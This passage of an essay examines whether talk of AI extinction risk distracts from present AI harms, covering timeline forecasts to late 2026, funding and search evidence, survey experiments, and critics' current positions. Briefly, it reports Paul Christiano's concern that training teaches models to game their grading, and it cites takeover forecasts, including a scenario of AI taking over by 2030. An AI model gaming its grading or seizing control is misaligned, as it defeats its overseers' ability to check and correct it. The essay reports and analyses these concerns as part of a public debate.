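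This makes his case less dependent on the forecast. Following the advice takes little effort and offers some protection against a backlash, so it can be worthwhile even if the backlash probably won't come.

### The forecast in late 2026

His belief that dangerous AI was more than ten years away has weakened most. Early signs suggested that forecasters like Barnett had been too cautious. Barnett and a co-author had bet that AI would reach at most one of a list of milestones by 2026, and Barnett conceded in March 2023, according to *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra and Davidson, who made two other well-known forecasts based on computing power, underestimated how fast effective computing power would grow. Barnett later expected AI to push American economic growth above 5% a year in about 10 to 15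 years, while Ege Erdil, a colleague at Epoch AI, expected that to take 30 years or more, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's own view had moved less by the spring of 2025. He said on the podcast that he had bet another scholar, at roughly even odds, that AGI would not arrive by 2030, but that he might not stand by the bet in a year. He still leaned towards the forecasts of 15 to 40 years, with a long tail beyond that, but was reluctant to dismiss the much shorter estimates from the heads of AI companies. If AGI did arrive, he put the chance of things going badly wrong at perhaps one in three.

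Since then AI has done things that few people expected so soon. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The same month Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. Christiano worried that training teaches models to game their grading, which would undermine hopes that the same training will keep them well behaved.

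These forecasts have changed before. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes how timelines shortened early that year, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then lengthened in the second half. Toby Ord, who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, told Wiblin in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. A mathematical proof also doesn't show that an AI could take over the world. But anyone who says "probably more than ten years" in December 2026 has much more to explain than Ó hÉigeartaigh did in 2023.

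His prediction that leaders would stop listening has been partly right. They did lose interest for a while, and earlier than he expected. He called the Paris summit of February 2025 "a real splash of cold water" because it sidelined many safety concerns. But the summit came less than two years after the CAIS statement, too soon for anyone to say that the predicted catastrophe had failed to arrive. On the podcast he was more worried about the belief that America and China were in an arms race, which he thought stifled international governance. The 2023 post doesn't mention this belief, which can lead governments to ignore a warning whether or not earlier warnings proved wrong.

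In September 2026 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Ó hÉigeartaigh had imagined people saying much the same in 2028. Within three weeks, though, Trump had announced an AI task force, according to the Washington Examiner. In November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported, and in December the White House said that six companies had agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters. The commitments are voluntary, and it isn't clear how much AI's progress influenced them. Still, the request for auditors shows that the government had not stopped listening. So far the commenter who expected AI to stay on the agenda looks closer to the truth than the one who expected people to relax.

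Nobody can yet check the central scene of his story, a 2028 in which no catastrophe has come and the public feels misled. By then people will also have newer warnings to look back on. The CAIS statement gave no date, but *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has AGI arriving by 2027 and AI taking over by 2030, according to 80,000 Hours. Christiano's three years end in November 2029. If 2029 passes without a catastrophe, that wouldn't prove Christiano wrong, because he warned of a high risk and not a certainty, but it would give sceptics a more specific warning to quote than the CAIS statement.

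## Whether extinction talk did distract, and where the exchange was left

Most of the critics asserted the distraction claim without testing it, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's replies in 2023 didn't test it either. To support the claim, a test would have to show that present harms received less concern, funding or regulation than they would have without the extinction talk. This is hard to show because ChatGPT had come out a few months before the warnings and raised interest in nearly everything to do with AI. Suppose a foundation spent $10 million addressing biased software in 2022 and $15 million in 2023, but would have spent $20 million in 2023 if nobody had mentioned extinction. Extinction talk would then have cost the field $5 million even though the foundation's spending rose.

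### The record from 2023

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, looked for evidence on whether talk of extinction risk distracts from present harms. He complained that people on both sides had been making confident claims without evidence.

He started with policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the CAIS statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that playing up hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislative attention, but called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference, though bills are much easier to introduce than to pass.

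The British government's AI Safety Summit that November fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international and national processes were better suited to dealing with bias and misinformation. Grunewald found this reasonable, since a summit suits global problems, but he still counted the summit's focus as some evidence that existential risk was crowding out other concerns.

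Funders don't seem to have lost interest in present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Its support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how long. Grants can take months to arrange, though, so funders may have decided on some of this money before the warnings.

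The evidence from Google searches was mixed. Grunewald estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 people, organisations and topics, most of them associated with AI ethics, while allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten of them he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1. These effects are fairly weak (0.3 standard deviations is the distance from the 50th to the 62nd percentile). They also depend on the assumption that nothing else drove both kinds of interest, which Grunewald admitted was probably false.

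Advocates of AI ethics gained Twitter followers at least as fast after the extinction warnings as before. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan had sudden jumps around the time of the warnings or soon after. But all three had publicly opposed the extinction talk, so people may have followed them because of that dispute rather than for their views on biased software.

Grunewald also considered a common retort, that nobody accuses people who worry about climate catastrophe of distracting from overfishing or habitat loss. He wasn't convinced, because few environmentalists care only about present harms and are therefore in a position to complain. He thought that perhaps more of them should complain, since air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. But he also cited Santosh Harish, an expert on air pollution, who thought that rich countries had turned to climate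 change after getting their own air pollution under control, and that poor countries had never forgotten about theirs.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought each piece of evidence was weak alone but that together they gave some reason to doubt the distraction claim, at least up to that point. That seems fair if the claim is that the effect was immediate and drastic, because if extinction talk had sharply reduced AI ethics funding within months, the grants should have shown some sign of it. He could easily have missed a slower or smaller loss.

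By the time he published, Grunewald no longer thought the question was important. He wanted people to argue about how big the risks are, because agreement on that would settle the disagreement over distraction. Extinction would deserve the attention if it were a real possibility, and none if the chance were minuscule. Some later critics have argued about the size of the risk. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, examines each step of the argument that an intelligence explosion would produce a superintelligence with lethally wrong goals. But a funder who takes both extinction risk and present harms seriously still needs to know whether talking about one takes money from the other.

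### Three experiments on public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested part of the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

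Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

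The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. In the first study they also raised the rating of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered it. The third study found a smaller rise of 0.12, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi had registered.

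The second study gave the critics the most support. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the correction. They also seemed to think immediate harms were more likely, by 0.36 points, but that result was much weaker after the correction. Neither effect appeared in the third study.

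There is little sign of distraction here. The third study did not replicate the second study's result, but half the second study's participants were British and the third had none, so an effect in Britain remains possible. It is also unclear how people understood the question about impact, because in the third study they gave existential risks about the same score as immediate risks such as biased software.

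In all conditions of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, after testing messages on 1,063 people. They argued that warnings of extinction had not led to lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rose more when people heard about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. If extinction talk moves the public so little, it probably doesn't draw much public concern away from anything else. That counts against the distraction claim, but also against the hope that such talk would build support for regulation.

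### Trade-offs that a survey can't detect

Some readers think the experiments settled the question. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from them that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, and said in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

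Someone filling in a survey can give every risk the highest rating, but a parliamentary committee has time for a limited number of hearings, and a foundation can't give the same dollar to two groups. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but their published test of the distraction claim relies on the ratings. The experiments also measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had already lived through a year of extinction coverage, so they can't show how that year's coverage had affected them.

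Officials can also change their priorities without the public changing its mind first. The organisers of the British summit could give three of the four roundtables to extreme risks even if no voter had become less worried about bias.

For this reason, the versions of the claim that have held up best are about institutions and money. AlgorithmWatch, for example, complained about the outsized resources of effective altruism and longtermism. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that companies talk about existential risk to look safety-minded while deflecting attention from the harm they do now, and that political leaders do so to cover their failure to deal with present problems. These arguments could be right even if public concern about bias never fell.

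Swoboda and colleagues doubted that the talk has these effects. They accepted that funding for generative AI had risen almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They argued that tech executives are prominent in policy debates but were powerful anyway, and that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. On politicians, they cited California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

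The veto is good evidence that extinction talk had not won over the governor. It is weaker evidence on whether such talk took time away from present harms, because legislators had already spent time on the bill and nobody knows how they would otherwise have used that time.

Swoboda and colleagues called the distraction claim "largely unsupported", but allowed that some distraction could occur in practice. For example, people worried about bias might want companies to clean prejudice and abuse out of their training data, but on some accounts of extinction risk, this would do nothing to reduce it. A regulator with a small staff would then have to choose which concern to address. The paper's evidence that attention to present harms has not declined comes partly from Grunewald, so it does not independently confirm his findings.

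In his answer to the *Nature* editorial, Huw Price argued that the bar for dismissing a risk should rise with the size of the possible disaster. He compared emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack can be fatal, with criminal courts, which try above all to avoid convicting the innocent. He thought AI called for the emergency room's approach, so the burden of proof fell on those who would dismiss the risk. One objection is that this rule would let anyone block anything by describing a big enough catastrophe. Price replied that the probabilities experts were giving for AI disaster were far from tiny.

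This is a strong reply to anyone who wants the subject dropped. It is weaker against Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, who never asked for that. The principle also doesn't show that attention to extinction takes nothing away from other concerns. An emergency room that treats every chest pain as a heart attack keeps other patients waiting, though the hospital may be right to accept that. Price considered the limits on money and time and concluded that they favour a "joined-up approach" to short-term and long-term risks, quoting the 2019 paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh in support.

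### Where the people stand

The forum thread of September 2023 ended without agreement on whether the critics would cooperate.

A few months later Ó hÉigeartaigh submitted a review article, *Extinction of the human species*, which came out in 2025. He limited it as far as possible to the question of "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?" He described three ways AI could lead to a global catastrophe: people could use it to fight more destructive wars, it could advance dangerous science faster than anyone can govern it, or people could lose control of a system with superhuman abilities. He linked the loss of control most directly to extinction, and noted that many leading researchers thought such outcomes highly unlikely. He also cited a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published on AI, in which 38% to 51%, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of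 extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more.

The distraction claim appears briefly in the article, in a more general form. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported the criticism that focusing on the extinction of humanity as a whole may draw attention away from catastrophes that peoples, particularly marginalised and indigenous ones, are already suffering. He also reported related complaints, including that a few rich countries are mainly responsible for advanced AI while the whole world bears the risk. He called these considerations important but didn't try to resolve them, because treating them in detail was outside the review's scope.

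His conclusion resembles his earlier case for cooperation, in which he argued that a civilisation that deals well with lesser catastrophes will be better placed to face a threat of extinction. But his examples were nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage, not discrimination or surveillance.

In the *Human extinction* podcast of April 2025, he said he might put the danger from AI somewhat higher than Toby Ord's estimate of one in ten for this century. He also said translators and graphic artists were already losing work to AI. He worried that as the damage to jobs spread, people would blame it on immigrants or the war in Ukraine. This is also a claim that something distracts from AI's present harms, but here the distraction is misplaced blame rather than talk of extinction.

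Among the critics, Narayanan has written most about where he stands now. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, and objected to both utopian and dystopian visions that treat it as something like a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation, STABL, to study how society can adapt to advanced AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. For instance, a new drug has to go through clinical trials however fast AI discovers it.

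They reject the view that superintelligence will sweep all such obstacles aside, which they attribute to many AI executives and, to their surprise, to some of the industry's strongest critics. They also reject the view that existing institutions should stay as they are and AI must fit around them. They want many defences against AI risks, of which alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is only one, and they say society's resilience is the most neglected. Narayanan, Lazar and Howard also wanted society to be better prepared for new risks in their 2023 article.

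Kapoor and colleagues also regret the polarisation between people who take the technology seriously and people who take the obstacles seriously, and they hope to collaborate with organisations on both sides. Ó hÉigeartaigh would probably welcome that, but they aren't agreeing with him, and the divide they describe is different from the one between present harms and extinction.

Other critics have changed their views less. Mark O'Connell's *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us all* (2026), published in the Irish Times in September, repeated the claim that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and help the industry attract investment. The same month, in *Big AI to humanity* (2026), Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, wrote that a catastrophe from failed alignment was becoming more plausible, but complained that science-fiction scenarios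 are mainly "a vessel for fear" and don't point to realistic changes in policy.

If anything, Bender's position has hardened. In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) reject what they call an "untenable middle ground", where people admit that the technology does harm but still allow for using it responsibly. They say they object to the systems, the companies behind them and the governments in those companies' thrall, not to individual users. They are writing about the use of AI, not extinction, but people who won't accept even "responsible" use seem unlikely to work with researchers trying to make the next model safe.
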